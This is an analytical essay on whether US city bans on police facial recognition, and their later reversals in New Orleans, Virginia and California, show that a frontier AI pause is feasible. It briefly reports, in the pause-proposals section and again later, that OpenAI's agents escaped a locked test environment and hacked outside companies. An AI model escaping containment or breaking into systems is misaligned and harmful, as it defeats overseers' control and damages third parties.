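# Whether bans on police facial recognition show that a frontier AI pause is feasible

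## Police facial recognition, city bans and the proposed AI pause

Facial recognition software compares an image of a face with stored images to find out or confirm who the person is. Police use it mostly to identify suspects caught on camera. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police and other city departments from using it, and by the end of 2020 Somerville, Oakland, Boston and Portland, Oregon, had passed bans too.

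Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. Some researchers and campaigners want a frontier pause, which would halt this work or force it to slow down, by law, by treaty or by agreement among the developers. Those who think a pause is possible cite the city bans as evidence that a society can consider an AI technology and reject it. Others reply that the cities gave up little, restricted only one narrow use and had no foreign rival racing them, and that some places later reversed their bans. Who is right depends on what the cities refused, what a pause would require and of whom, and which of several meanings "feasible" has.

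### How a police search works

A facial recognition search starts with a photograph of the person police want to identify, called the probe image. ABA Journal's *As facial recognition software becomes more ubiquitous* describes a 2015 case from Jacksonville, Florida. An undercover officer bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man who gave his name only as "Midnight", while a second officer photographed him on an old phone. Police then ran the grainy pictures through a facial recognition system belonging to the sheriff of another county, Pinellas. The sheriff makes the system available to police across the state and to federal agencies.

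The software in such a system has three parts, described in the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). A detector finds the face in the picture and may rotate, centre and resize it. The resulting crop is typically between 112 × 112 and 256 × 256 pixels, too coarse to show skin pores. A neural network then turns the pixels into a template, which is a list of numbers. Developers train the network on pictures of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, so that two photographs of one person give similar templates despite changes in lighting, pose or age. Finally, a comparator takes two templates and produces a similarity score, often between 0 and 1.

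To search, the software repeats that comparison for every face in a database, or gallery, of mugshots or driving licence photographs. If *p* is the template of the probe image and *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the templates in the gallery, the software computes the score *s*(*p*, *g*ᵢ) for each of the *n* entries and returns the *k* entries with the highest scores, leaving out any that score below a threshold *t*. Both *k* and *t* are settings, as the National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, explains in a test report on police software. They matter most when the wanted person has no photograph in the gallery. The software should then return an empty list, but if *t* is too low it returns the nearest lookalikes, and the top match is somebody who had nothing to do with the crime.

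In Jacksonville, the system returned several candidates, including Willie Allen Lynch, a local man with a criminal record. The two officers identified him as the seller, and he received an eight-year sentence. His lawyer learned of the search eight days before the trial, and the trial court refused to order the prosecution to disclose the other candidates.

On paper, then, people make the final decision about the candidates the software suggests. The US Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security advise police to treat candidates only as investigative leads, never as the sole basis for identification or probable cause, and to review the top candidates by hand before choosing one. It is less clear how much more evidence an officer needs to make an arrest. Clare Garvie, who studied police use of the technology at Georgetown University, told ABA Journal that many jurisdictions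 had no settled answer.

Accuracy depends heavily on how the photographs were taken. With the leading algorithms of 2023 and a mugshot database of 12 million people, 99.9% of searches return the correct entry, according to the National Academies. That figure comes from posed pictures of cooperative subjects in standard lighting. Accuracy falls sharply without those conditions, all of which are missing from a phone picture taken at a drug deal.

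The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) distinguishes two uses of the software. Verification is a one-to-one check, such as unlocking a phone or matching a traveller to a passport. Identification is a one-to-many search, like the one the Jacksonville police ran. Live facial recognition is identification performed on camera feeds in real time. The watchlist may be short, but the system checks everyone who walks past the camera against it. In 2016, Seattle's police adopted a policy that allowed searches on stored images but ruled out real-time tracking. American trials of live recognition were going badly at the time of the first bans. In a 2018 pilot on a New York bridge, the system detected no faces within acceptable parameters, according to an internal email quoted by ABA Journal. City politicians were therefore voting on both a search tool that many American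 police forces already used and a surveillance tool that few could yet make work.

### Why cities acted, and in what order

The San Francisco ordinance grew out of an error by an automatic licence-plate reader, which wrongly flagged Denise Green's Lexus as stolen. Six officers forced her out of the car and onto her knees at gunpoint, and the city paid $500,000 to settle the lawsuits. As Mehrotra reported in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (2019), officials came to see the plate reader's flaws as one part of a wider potential for abuse. The ordinance requires departments to get approval before they acquire any surveillance equipment, and it bans only facial recognition outright.

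Supporters of the ban complained that the software made more mistakes with some people than with others. An aide to Aaron Peskin, the city supervisor who sponsored the law, cited inaccuracy with darker and female faces. The best-known figures at the time came from a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Face++ were between 8.1% and 20.6% less accurate on women's faces than on men's. Those figures support the complaint only indirectly, because the study tested whether software could tell a person's sex from a face, which is a different task from finding that face in a gallery of photos.

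Tests of face matching itself, however, do show a gap between demographic groups. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 government-sponsored study of 158 systems in which 99% gave higher similarity scores to lighter-skinned participants. The National Academies concluded in 2024 that differences between groups persisted even in the most accurate algorithms. They also found that the gap in missed matches is extremely small when both photographs are good but can become significant when they are not. Police often have to work with bad photographs, so the cities' worry was more justified than the figures available to them in 2019 could show.

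Such errors do their most visible harm when they lead to wrongful arrests. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop, after software matched a still from the shop's security video to his driving licence photograph. He had not committed the theft, and prosecutors dropped the case. His arrest became the standard example in the debate, but San Francisco, Somerville and Oakland had already voted for their bans, acting on a danger they foresaw.

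Above all, they foresaw mass surveillance. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union who helped draft the San Francisco law, pointed to China's use of facial recognition to track and control populations. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, told Mehrotra that his biggest concern was that the technology would "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance". Better software strengthens this objection, even as it weakens the complaint that facial recognition misidentifies people. Technical progress is therefore more likely to undermine a ban that rests mainly on error rates than one that rests on a dislike of being watched.

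Opponents of the bans mostly conceded that there were reasons to worry about police facial recognition, but disputed the remedy. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wanted safeguards on police use instead of a ban. Frank Noto, president of the residents' group Stop Crime SF, would have accepted a moratorium, which is a ban with an end date or a condition for lifting it. He called a permanent ban "stupid" because it would prevent uses such as finding a kidnap victim or a lost person with dementia.

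The Board of Supervisors passed the ordinance on 14 May 2019 by 8 votes to 1. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco* reports that the supervisors that day discussed the burden the wider law would place on the police, the transit system and other agencies, but did not debate the ban itself. The one opponent, the former prosecutor Catherine Stefani, said she worried about politicizing such decisions.

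Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland passed their own bans later the same year. Catherine Crump, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABA Journal that she had never seen communities put a moratorium on a surveillance technology; they usually argued about it, promised oversight and then adopted it. Boston and Portland passed bans in 2020. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026) includes them alongside governments that stopped short of a city-wide ban. California, for instance, imposed a temporary moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras, while Washington and Colorado allowed the technology on conditions such as testing and accountability reports.

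### Three proposals for a pause

San Francisco's ordinance is a use ban, which forbids named actors from using a technology but leaves others free to build, sell or use it. People who call for a frontier pause usually mean a development ban, which forbids anyone it covers from building the technology or making it more capable. Their proposals differ, though, and a less demanding one may be feasible even if a more demanding one is not.

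The first prominent call for a pause was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

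The institute's staff narrowed the request a few days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), but the labs did not pause. The staff said that other AI research could continue, products already on the market could stay there, and the pause would bind only the very few organisations able to train such models. They answered the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant by saying that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. An inspector could in principle measure that computation, but somebody would have to choose the threshold and revise it as developers learn to get more out of the same computation.

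The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, makes a much larger demand in far fewer words. It calls for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. This is a moratorium by the definition above, since it has conditions for its end, but it has no end date and could last for decades. The statement is not addressed to anyone in particular. It also does not explain how to recognise in advance that a training run will lead to superintelligence. Without such a test, a developer could keep scaling up its models and deny that the prohibition applied. The statement's brevity helped it attract signatories as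 different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They added that competitive pressure keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as conceding afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

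The employees' request is modest compared with their alarm. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they are not calling for a stop or a pause. They want the tools that a pause would need, which they believe the world does not have. By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Among them are Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports OpenAI's public response, which was that frontier development may one day speed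 up so much that the world has to pace it. In 2023, calls to slow development had come mostly from outside the AI companies. Some of the companies' own leaders were now asking for the means to do it, but they had not agreed to use them.

### What "feasible" means

A measure can be feasible in four senses, and it can succeed in one but fail in another. Someone with the power to adopt it must do so, it must last, the people it binds must obey it, and it must stop the activity rather than move it elsewhere.

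Several city councils have voted to ban police facial recognition, which shows that such bans can be adopted. Adoption is also the part of an AI pause that campaigners are most optimistic about. In *The Feasibility of a Pause*, the campaign group PauseAI cites polls in which almost 70% of people support a pause on AI development and more than 60% support an international treaty against artificial general intelligence. Such polls measure only stated support. A city ban needs a majority on one council, while a frontier pause needs a national legislature, a treaty among governments or an agreement among competing companies, and any of these can fail to act even when most voters favor a pause.

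The labs could have complied fully with the 2023 letter and resumed training by the autumn. A prohibition on superintelligence would have to last until its two conditions were met, through elections, changes of government and a growing temptation to defect. The city bans also had no end date, so their later history, including repeals and lapses elsewhere in the country, is more relevant to the prohibition than to the 2023 pause.

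A police force could fully obey a facial recognition ban while the searches it was meant to end continued elsewhere. An officer in a city with a ban breaks the rule if he uses the software himself, but depending on the wording, he may not break it by asking a neighbouring force or a private party to run the photograph and send back a name. San Francisco's law as passed in 2019 did not stop companies or individuals from using facial recognition or from sharing footage with the police during an investigation, as Mehrotra noted on the day of the vote.

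PauseAI argues that a pause has an advantage in compliance, because training the largest models takes specialised chips that very few companies can supply. It says that only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, only TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia designs the best processors. The claim about Nvidia is too strong, because Google trains models on chips it designs itself, but the general point stands, since large stocks of hardware are harder to hide than a facial recognition search on an officer's laptop. Whether governments could track that hardware well enough is a technical question, and city bans provide no evidence on it.

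Displacement looks like the hardest problem for a pause. If one developer stops and its rivals do not, frontier development continues at the rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* describes the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might prefer to slow down together but each company or country loses ground if it slows alone. The Future of Life Institute answered in 2023 that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That may be true, but it does not support a longer pause. PauseAI argues that a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, would be enough to begin with, because China and the rest of the world are well behind. That argument holds only while the lead lasts, and a pause would probably shrink it.

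None of this settles whether a pause would be wise. San Francisco adopted its ban although Castro thought it a mistake, and someone could think a pause urgent yet expect every attempt to fail. PauseAI ends its case by urging readers to try even if they think success improbable, which is a reason to join a campaign but does not make success more likely. People's beliefs about a technology's drawbacks and dangers do affect feasibility, whether or not they are right, because officials vote for what they or their voters want, and a measure that looks burdensome attracts fewer votes and more evasion.

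## What each side infers from the bans

In January 2020 the New York Times revealed that Clearview AI, a little-known start-up, had collected billions of photographs from the web and was letting American police search them by face. David Scalzo, an investor in the company, doubted that any law could stop such a product. He said it might lead to a dystopian future "or something, but you can't ban ...", according to the Australian magazine Inside Story.

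The magazine's writer replied to Scalzo that several American cities had already banned facial recognition, at least for their own police. The writer also cited older cases, saying that societies have suspended technologies such as nuclear power and gene editing while they worked out whether the harm outweighed the good, and that some of those suspensions became permanent.

Those who think the bans show a pause is feasible start by arguing that people can reject an AI product even after it works. By 2019 companies were marketing facial recognition, it worked well enough for police forces across the country to use it, and its defenders could argue that it might find kidnap victims. Elected councils in San Francisco and other cities heard the arguments and banned police from using it anyway.

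### A precedent for other technologies

A few weeks after Oakland's vote, Kentaro Toyama, who studies the social effects of digital technology at the University of Michigan, drew a much wider conclusion in *Bring on the Technology Bans* (2019). He noted that Congress had begun hearings on facial recognition and that members of both parties disagreed only about how far restrictions should go. He took the vote and the response in Congress as a sign of how the public and politicians might respond to later technologies, especially those that use AI. He wanted governments to consider bans and moratoriums on other emerging technologies too, though not necessarily permanent or absolute ones.

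Toyama argues that most new digital products meet no pressing need. People can wait a day for a parcel instead of having a drone deliver it within the hour. He adds that inventors underestimate the harm their products will do, and that released software is hard to recall. China, Russia and North Korea, for instance, carried out attacks with hacking techniques stolen from the US National Security Agency. Finally, technology companies have the money to outlast their critics. He concludes that these companies should need legal and social permission before they put a powerful product on the market.

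Toyama would place the burden of proof on a company that wants to sell something. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter applied the same principle earlier, to companies that want to train an AI system. In the text reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), they wrote that developers should build powerful AI systems only once they have good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

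Parts of Toyama's argument fit frontier AI badly. Few people would miss one-hour drone delivery, but the developers of frontier AI promise new medicines and faster science, and many people believe them. His point that software can't be recalled can support either side. It gives governments a reason to act before a program exists, which favours a development ban. But Toyama also uses it to explain why software is harder to control than nuclear weapons, which take large resources to design, build and test, and which only eight or nine countries have. Frontier AI resembles both, because a thief can copy a finished model like any other file, but training one takes the conspicuous hardware that PauseAI hopes governments will track.

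A use ban might also slow development by shrinking the market. An advocate of a moratorium on facial recognition, interviewed for VentureBeat's *Facial recognition policy makers debate temporary moratorium vs permanent ban* (2019), asked why companies would put resources into a product that nobody was allowed to buy. This reasoning is sound for a product with one main type of customer, but developers sell general-purpose models to programmers, students, law firms and hospitals, so losing any one of these groups would do little to discourage them.

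Campaigners against other uses of AI treat the city bans as a model. ARTICLE 19 (2024), an organisation that defends freedom of expression, published a guide for groups that want AI "red lines", meaning outright bans, and most of its examples of success are American cities. ARTICLE 19 gives much of the credit to campaigners and adds that a moratorium can prepare the way for a permanent ban. It also reports that very few legislatures have drawn any red line, and that well-organised campaigns elsewhere have failed, including one over the European Union's AI Act. Most of the guide concerns facial recognition and other biometric technology, including software that claims to read emotions. Only one sentence covers calls to ban large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and it describes those calls as "relatively less mature". The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) drew a general lesson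 about governance and public trust from the bans, but only for AI in policing.

### Other technologies that people held back

People who argue that frontier AI itself could slow down have mostly used other precedents. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued against the common belief that technology follows a fixed path and that trying to leave it would be futile and extreme. She pointed out that most possible technologies are never built because they are useless, and that people also hold back many that would be worth a lot of money. Her examples include nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, genetically modified food, human cloning and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that she says was killing 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

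She suspects that economic forces are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. That delay came from neglect rather than a decision to hold back, however, and frontier AI is not being neglected. Her example of human genetic modification is better. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued it, without any explicit agreement, although it might make them more competitive. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

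*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects less familiar cases. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. Nobody built the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. For centuries people in England did not pursue mechanised sawmills, because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

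Maas thinks people undercount such cases of restraint. They remember the weapons that spread and the treaties that failed, but overlook the weapons that nobody built. When they do come across one, they tend to assume that it would never have worked. Maas concedes that they are sometimes right, because the project's own backers had decided that it was unworkable, too expensive or redundant. It is often hard to tell those cases from the ones in which people held back out of fear or principle. Maas shows that restraint happens more often than people remember, but a list of successes can't show how often it works when somebody badly wants the technology, because the list leaves out the technologies that somebody tried and failed to stop.

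States and companies have found it easier to hold back alone when a technology would take a long time to build, with an uncertain reward and nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He is also careful about AI because he finds these conditions weaker or absent there.

Facial recognition is more like AI in this respect than Teller's bomb was. Several companies were already selling it, and of the conditions on Maas's list, only public dislike was clearly present. That would be a good reason to add the city bans to the list of precedents, except that no developer of facial recognition had to stop, because the councils were only deciding what their own staff could use.

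Maas and Grace do not mention the facial recognition bans, and PauseAI does not cite them in its case for feasibility. PauseAI relies instead on treaties such as the Montreal Protocol, which ended production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and on the 2005 United Nations declaration calling on states to ban human cloning. About 60 countries have since banned cloning wholly or partly, without a binding treaty, and PauseAI says there has been no verified case of a cloned human. Toyama comes closest to connecting the bans with a frontier pause, but he wrote more than three years before the first prominent call for one, and he had drones, virtual reality and faked videos in mind.

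Grace argues that countries do not need a central agreement to slow a technology, because similar local rules can spread from place to place once enough people dislike it. The facial recognition bans spread this way, which could support the comparison with a pause. Somerville and Oakland followed San Francisco within months, and no higher authority told them to. But each new city ban covered another police force, whereas a local ban on training frontier models has an effect only where somebody would otherwise have trained one. A pause would therefore depend on bans from a few particular legislatures, such as California's, and even twenty bans elsewhere could not replace theirs.

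### Why the bans might not transfer

In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar find mostly failures of restraint in the same history. They wrote the book in the voice of Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI. He says that "proliferation is the default": almost every foundational technology since fire and stone tools has followed a "seemingly immutable law" of becoming cheaper and easier to use and then spreading everywhere.

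His explanation is that nobody is in charge of invention. Researchers, entrepreneurs and political leaders compete with one another, each for their own reasons, and if one stops the others carry on. He defines containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially close down a technology, and writes that containing AI and synthetic biology does not currently look possible. He expects people to demand bans and moratoriums but thinks they are unlikely to work. The technologies are so valuable, strategically and commercially, that he cannot see how anyone would persuade states or companies to give them up unilaterally. He also considers a ban dangerous in itself, because societies whose technology stagnates tend to become unstable and lose the ability to solve their problems.

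Suleyman writes that he would like nothing more than for somebody to prove this conclusion wrong, and a later chapter is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". He also supports bans on some uses of AI. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he said that AI should be banned entirely in some situations, such as election campaigns, and he praised the strict licensing of aircraft as a successful case of containment. Someone with these views can support every city ban on facial recognition and still expect a frontier pause to fail.

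His law also leaves some room for a pause, because it describes how technologies spread, and a pause is meant to stop the most advanced systems from becoming more powerful. A technology can spread without becoming more powerful. According to *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, about ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have them, and the most powerful bomb ever tested exploded in 1961. More countries got the bomb after that, but nobody tested a bigger one. A frontier pause could similarly let existing models spread while no one trained a stronger one, although a rival would gain far more from a stronger model than from a bigger bomb.

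Sceptics who address the bans directly have four replies:

- The refusal was cheap, since San Francisco's police were not using facial recognition at the time, as MIT Technology Review noted.
- The San Francisco ban was narrow and, as KQED's *San Francisco Bans City Departments from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) points out, did not apply to individuals or businesses.
- Some places changed their minds, among them New Orleans, which lifted its ban and, Governing reports, now allows searches in investigations of 47 types of crime.
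- No city was in a race with a foreign rival that would gain power over it by using the software.

A defender of the bans could accept all four replies and still hold that the cities refused a technology. But the replies give reasons to expect a different result when the refusal is expensive, covers a whole field of research and leaves an opening for a competitor.

Grace uses a simple game to dispute the last reply's assumption that AI developers are in a race. Two sides each hold 10 units of value and choose whether to build a powerful AI, which costs 1 unit. If either side builds, there is a probability *q* that the AI destroys everything and both sides lose their 10 units. If the world survives, a side that built alone takes the other's 10 units, but if both built, neither takes anything. One side's average payoffs are as follows.

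| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | 9 − 20*q* | −1 − 10*q* |

When *q* is 0, this is an ordinary arms race, and building is the better choice whatever the other side does. When *q* is 1, building is suicide, and neither side has a reason to do it. Grace works out the case in which *q* is 0.5. Building alone yields −1, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint, but if the other side builds, joining in yields −6, which is better than the −10 from holding back. Each side therefore does best by copying the other, and with Grace's payoffs this holds whenever *q* is between 0.45 and 0.9. Two governments in that range could both hold back without either being tempted to cheat, as long as each trusted the other to do the same.

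In Grace's game, whether the players race depends partly on how dangerous they believe AI is, but the game does not rule out a race among the real players. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5% to 10%, and in her game any figure below 45% produces an arms race. She admits that the payoffs are invented, and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building the AI, which would lower the threshold. How far it would fall depends on what each government thinks it stands to lose. Police facial recognition could not destroy the city that adopted it, so the councils never faced a choice of this kind, and we cannot infer from their votes how governments would make it.

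### Supporters of the bans who distrust the pause

Some of those most willing to refuse facial recognition were unimpressed by the pause letter. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman explained why in Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023), which begins with prisons. In 2020, after a campaign that had started in 2003, the American Institute of Architects forbade its members to design execution chambers or cells for prolonged solitary confinement. The obvious objection was that somebody would design the cells anyway, so it had better be somebody who cared about the prisoners. The campaigners replied that a better-designed cell still serves an unjust system, and the institute eventually agreed.

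Zuckerman found the same dispute in AI. Chelsea Barabas, a doctoral student at MIT, was on a team that hoped to improve the algorithms that advise judges on whether to release a defendant before trial. Community organisers convinced her that better predictions about defendants would help to keep an unjust system going. The team modelled the judges instead, building a tool that estimated the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty.

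Zuckerman applies this reasoning to the police. By his count, more than 20 American cities and states had banned or restricted police facial recognition, though some had since reversed their decisions. Where surveillance falls more heavily on poor and marginalised people than on the wealthy, he thinks refusing the software may be better than making it more accurate and less biased, because greater accuracy would not change whom the police watch.

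He complains that the pause letter's signatories dwelt on distant threats and mentioned only one near-term danger, political disinformation. He adds that warning that a product could end the world may also advertise it. He also calls six months "weak tea" for a threat of extinction, given how little governments have achieved on climate change in decades. This last complaint applies only to a short pause, and he never argues that a pause is impossible.

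Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the 2018 study of face-analysis errors, also rejected the letter, as did Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell. The three had worked together on a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots", which the letter cited in support. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

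DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, published a joint reply from Gebru and her co-authors on the paper two days after Daily Nous reprinted the letter. They accused the signatories of spreading fear and hype about imaginary "powerful digital minds" while AI already in use was harming people through the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and holding them accountable for what their products do. Like campaigners for a pause, they denied that the race to build larger systems was inevitable. They called it "not a preordained path" but a set of decisions driven by profit, which regulation should shape.

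The history of the bans does not fit these critics' distinction between present and speculative harms very well. The first cities voted before the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, chiefly because they feared mass surveillance of a kind that existed in China but not yet in the United States. In 2023 nobody could point to a comparable example of the dangers the pause letter described, but since July 2026 campaigners have been able to cite the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test and broke into other companies' systems. That incident is still a long way from extinction, but "imaginary" is no longer an accurate description of the dangers.

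The critics' distrust does affect whether anyone would adopt a pause. The movement against police facial recognition has persuaded city councils to restrict one AI technology, so it would be a valuable ally for campaigners who want a legislature to restrict another. But in 2023 some of its best-known members thought the pause campaign was a distraction. Pause campaigners have different concerns and allies, so they do not automatically inherit the movement's experience and public support.

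### What one refusal can prove

An existence proof is a single real case that refutes the claim that something never happens. San Francisco's ban refutes the claim that no elected body will refuse a working AI product, and it would do so even if every other city in the world had bought the software. Scalzo's "you can't ban it" is also a claim of this type, at least if he meant that no government could forbid its own police to use the product.

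More careful believers in inevitability allow for some refusals. Grace cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Under this conjecture, any number of cities or countries can refuse a technology, as long as somebody eventually builds it. Facial recognition existed before San Francisco voted and kept improving afterwards, so the ban is not a counterexample. The ban doesn't refute Suleyman either, because he says only that "almost every" foundational technology spreads.

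Even where an existence proof succeeds, it says little about likelihood. A person who has won the lottery proves that people can win it. To learn how likely a frontier pause is, one has to ask how much more probable the city bans would be in a world where costly restraint of AI is possible than in a world where it is not. Bayes' rule turns the answer into a new probability. Let *H* be the hypothesis that costly AI restraint is possible and *E* the refusal that somebody has observed. Then

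*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) ÷ [*P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) + *P*(*E* | not *H*) × *P*(not *H*)].

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose someone gives *H* a probability of 20%, then learns of a refusal that required little sacrifice. Such refusals are common whether or not *H* is true, so let the probability of seeing one be 95% if *H* is true and 80% if it is false. The probability of *H* then rises by about three percentage points, to 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.64), or about 23%.

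Now suppose that a government gave up something it badly wanted while a rival carried on. Let the probability of seeing such a hard refusal be 30% if *H* is true and 5% if it is false. The probability of *H* then rises from 20% to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.04), or 60%. A hard refusal is much less probable than an easy one whether or not *H* is true, but it is six times as probable if *H* is true as if it is false, and that ratio determines how far the probability of *H* moves. For the easy refusal, the ratio is less than 1.2. If this person looks for a hard refusal and finds none, the same numbers reduce the 20% to about 16%.

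The bans in Zuckerman's 20 or so places are not independent evidence, because campaigners took the idea from one council to the next, often with the same arguments. Counting each ban as a separate easy refusal would lift the probability from 20% to about 89% after twenty updates, but repeated updating of this kind is valid only if the cases are independent of one another, given *H* or its opposite. Once San Francisco had shown that a ban was popular and required little sacrifice, a similar city could be expected to vote for one whether or not anybody could restrain AI when that meant giving up a lot. The later bans therefore add much less than the first one did, and a ban in a place with different politics, or a serious crime problem, would add more than another in a similar city.

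Much of the dispute therefore comes down to how much the bans required councils to give up. The sceptics' points about sacrifice and foreign rivals are reasons to think it was little. Reversals can weaken the case for a pause further. If councils tend to keep a ban while they give up nothing and drop it once it requires a sacrifice, that pattern is more probable if restraint requiring sacrifice is impossible. Someone who initially put the probability that such restraint is possible at 20% should then lower that estimate.

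## Whether the bans lasted

A ban on police facial recognition can end or weaken in several ways. A council can repeal it or amend it to allow some of the forbidden searches. If it has an end date, it expires unless a majority votes to renew it. A ban can also stay in the code unchanged while later laws exempt more and more equipment from it. The table covers twelve of the best-known American measures.

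| Place | Adopted | Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 2019 | Ban on use by city departments | In force, but police drones arguably exempt since 2024 |
| Somerville | 2019 | Ban on city use | No repeal known, unconfirmed |
| Oakland | 2019 | Ban on city use | No repeal known, unconfirmed |
| California | 2019 | Three-year moratorium for police body cameras | Expired January 2023 |
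| Boston | 2020 | Ban on city use | No repeal known, unconfirmed |
| Portland, Oregon | 2020 | Ban on city use and on private use in places open to the public | No repeal known, unconfirmed |
| Vermont | 2020 | Statewide ban on police use | No repeal known, unconfirmed |
| Madison | 2020 | Ban on city use, with exceptions | No repeal known, unconfirmed |
| New Orleans | December 2020 | Ban on city use | Amended July 2022 to allow searches for listed crimes |
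| Virginia | 2021 | Ban on direct use by local and campus police | Replaced in 2022 by a law allowing listed uses; terms since July 2026 unconfirmed |
| Maine | 2021 | Statewide limits on government use, with exceptions | No repeal known, unconfirmed |
| Baltimore | 2021 | Moratorium that exempted the police, due to end in December 2022 | Renewal unconfirmed |

The outcome is clear in only four of the twelve cases. San Francisco's ban survives, but New Orleans amended its ban, Virginia replaced its ban with a more permissive law, and California let its moratorium expire. Repeals are more likely to make news than bans that stay in force, so these four cases probably overstate how often bans are reversed. Most of the other eight measures have probably survived. Baltimore's is the most likely exception because it had an end date.

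A longer list also suggests that reversals are uncommon. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, counted Vermont and 21 local governments in other states that had banned police use at some point by March 2023. Governing's *How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?* cites this count and adds that at least one city had later eased its ban. That is one known reversal in 22, although every ban on the list was less than four years old. Cities also kept passing bans. Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum* reports that the Anchorage Assembly voted 10 to 1 in April 2023 to ban facial recognition by city agencies, with exceptions that include searches for missing children and investigations shared with other agencies.

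### New Orleans

The New Orleans police denied for years that they used facial recognition. In November 2020 a local news site, The Lens, reported that they did, and a month later the city council banned it, along with crime-forecasting software and some other surveillance tools. The council had repeatedly put off the vote over the previous year, and the version it passed was less ambitious than the original draft (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, 2020).

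The ban lasted 19 months. On 21 July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use facial recognition again to investigate certain crimes. The ban had passed when crime was low, Insurance Journal (2022) notes, but by summer 2022 killings had reached numbers last seen in the mid-2000s, after Hurricane Katrina. Halfway through the year New Orleans led the country in murders, according to the Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022). Mayor LaToya Cantrell, who had asked for the change, called the software a "valuable, force multiplying tool" in the City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022). Several civic groups supported her, Myers reported for the Times-Picayune.

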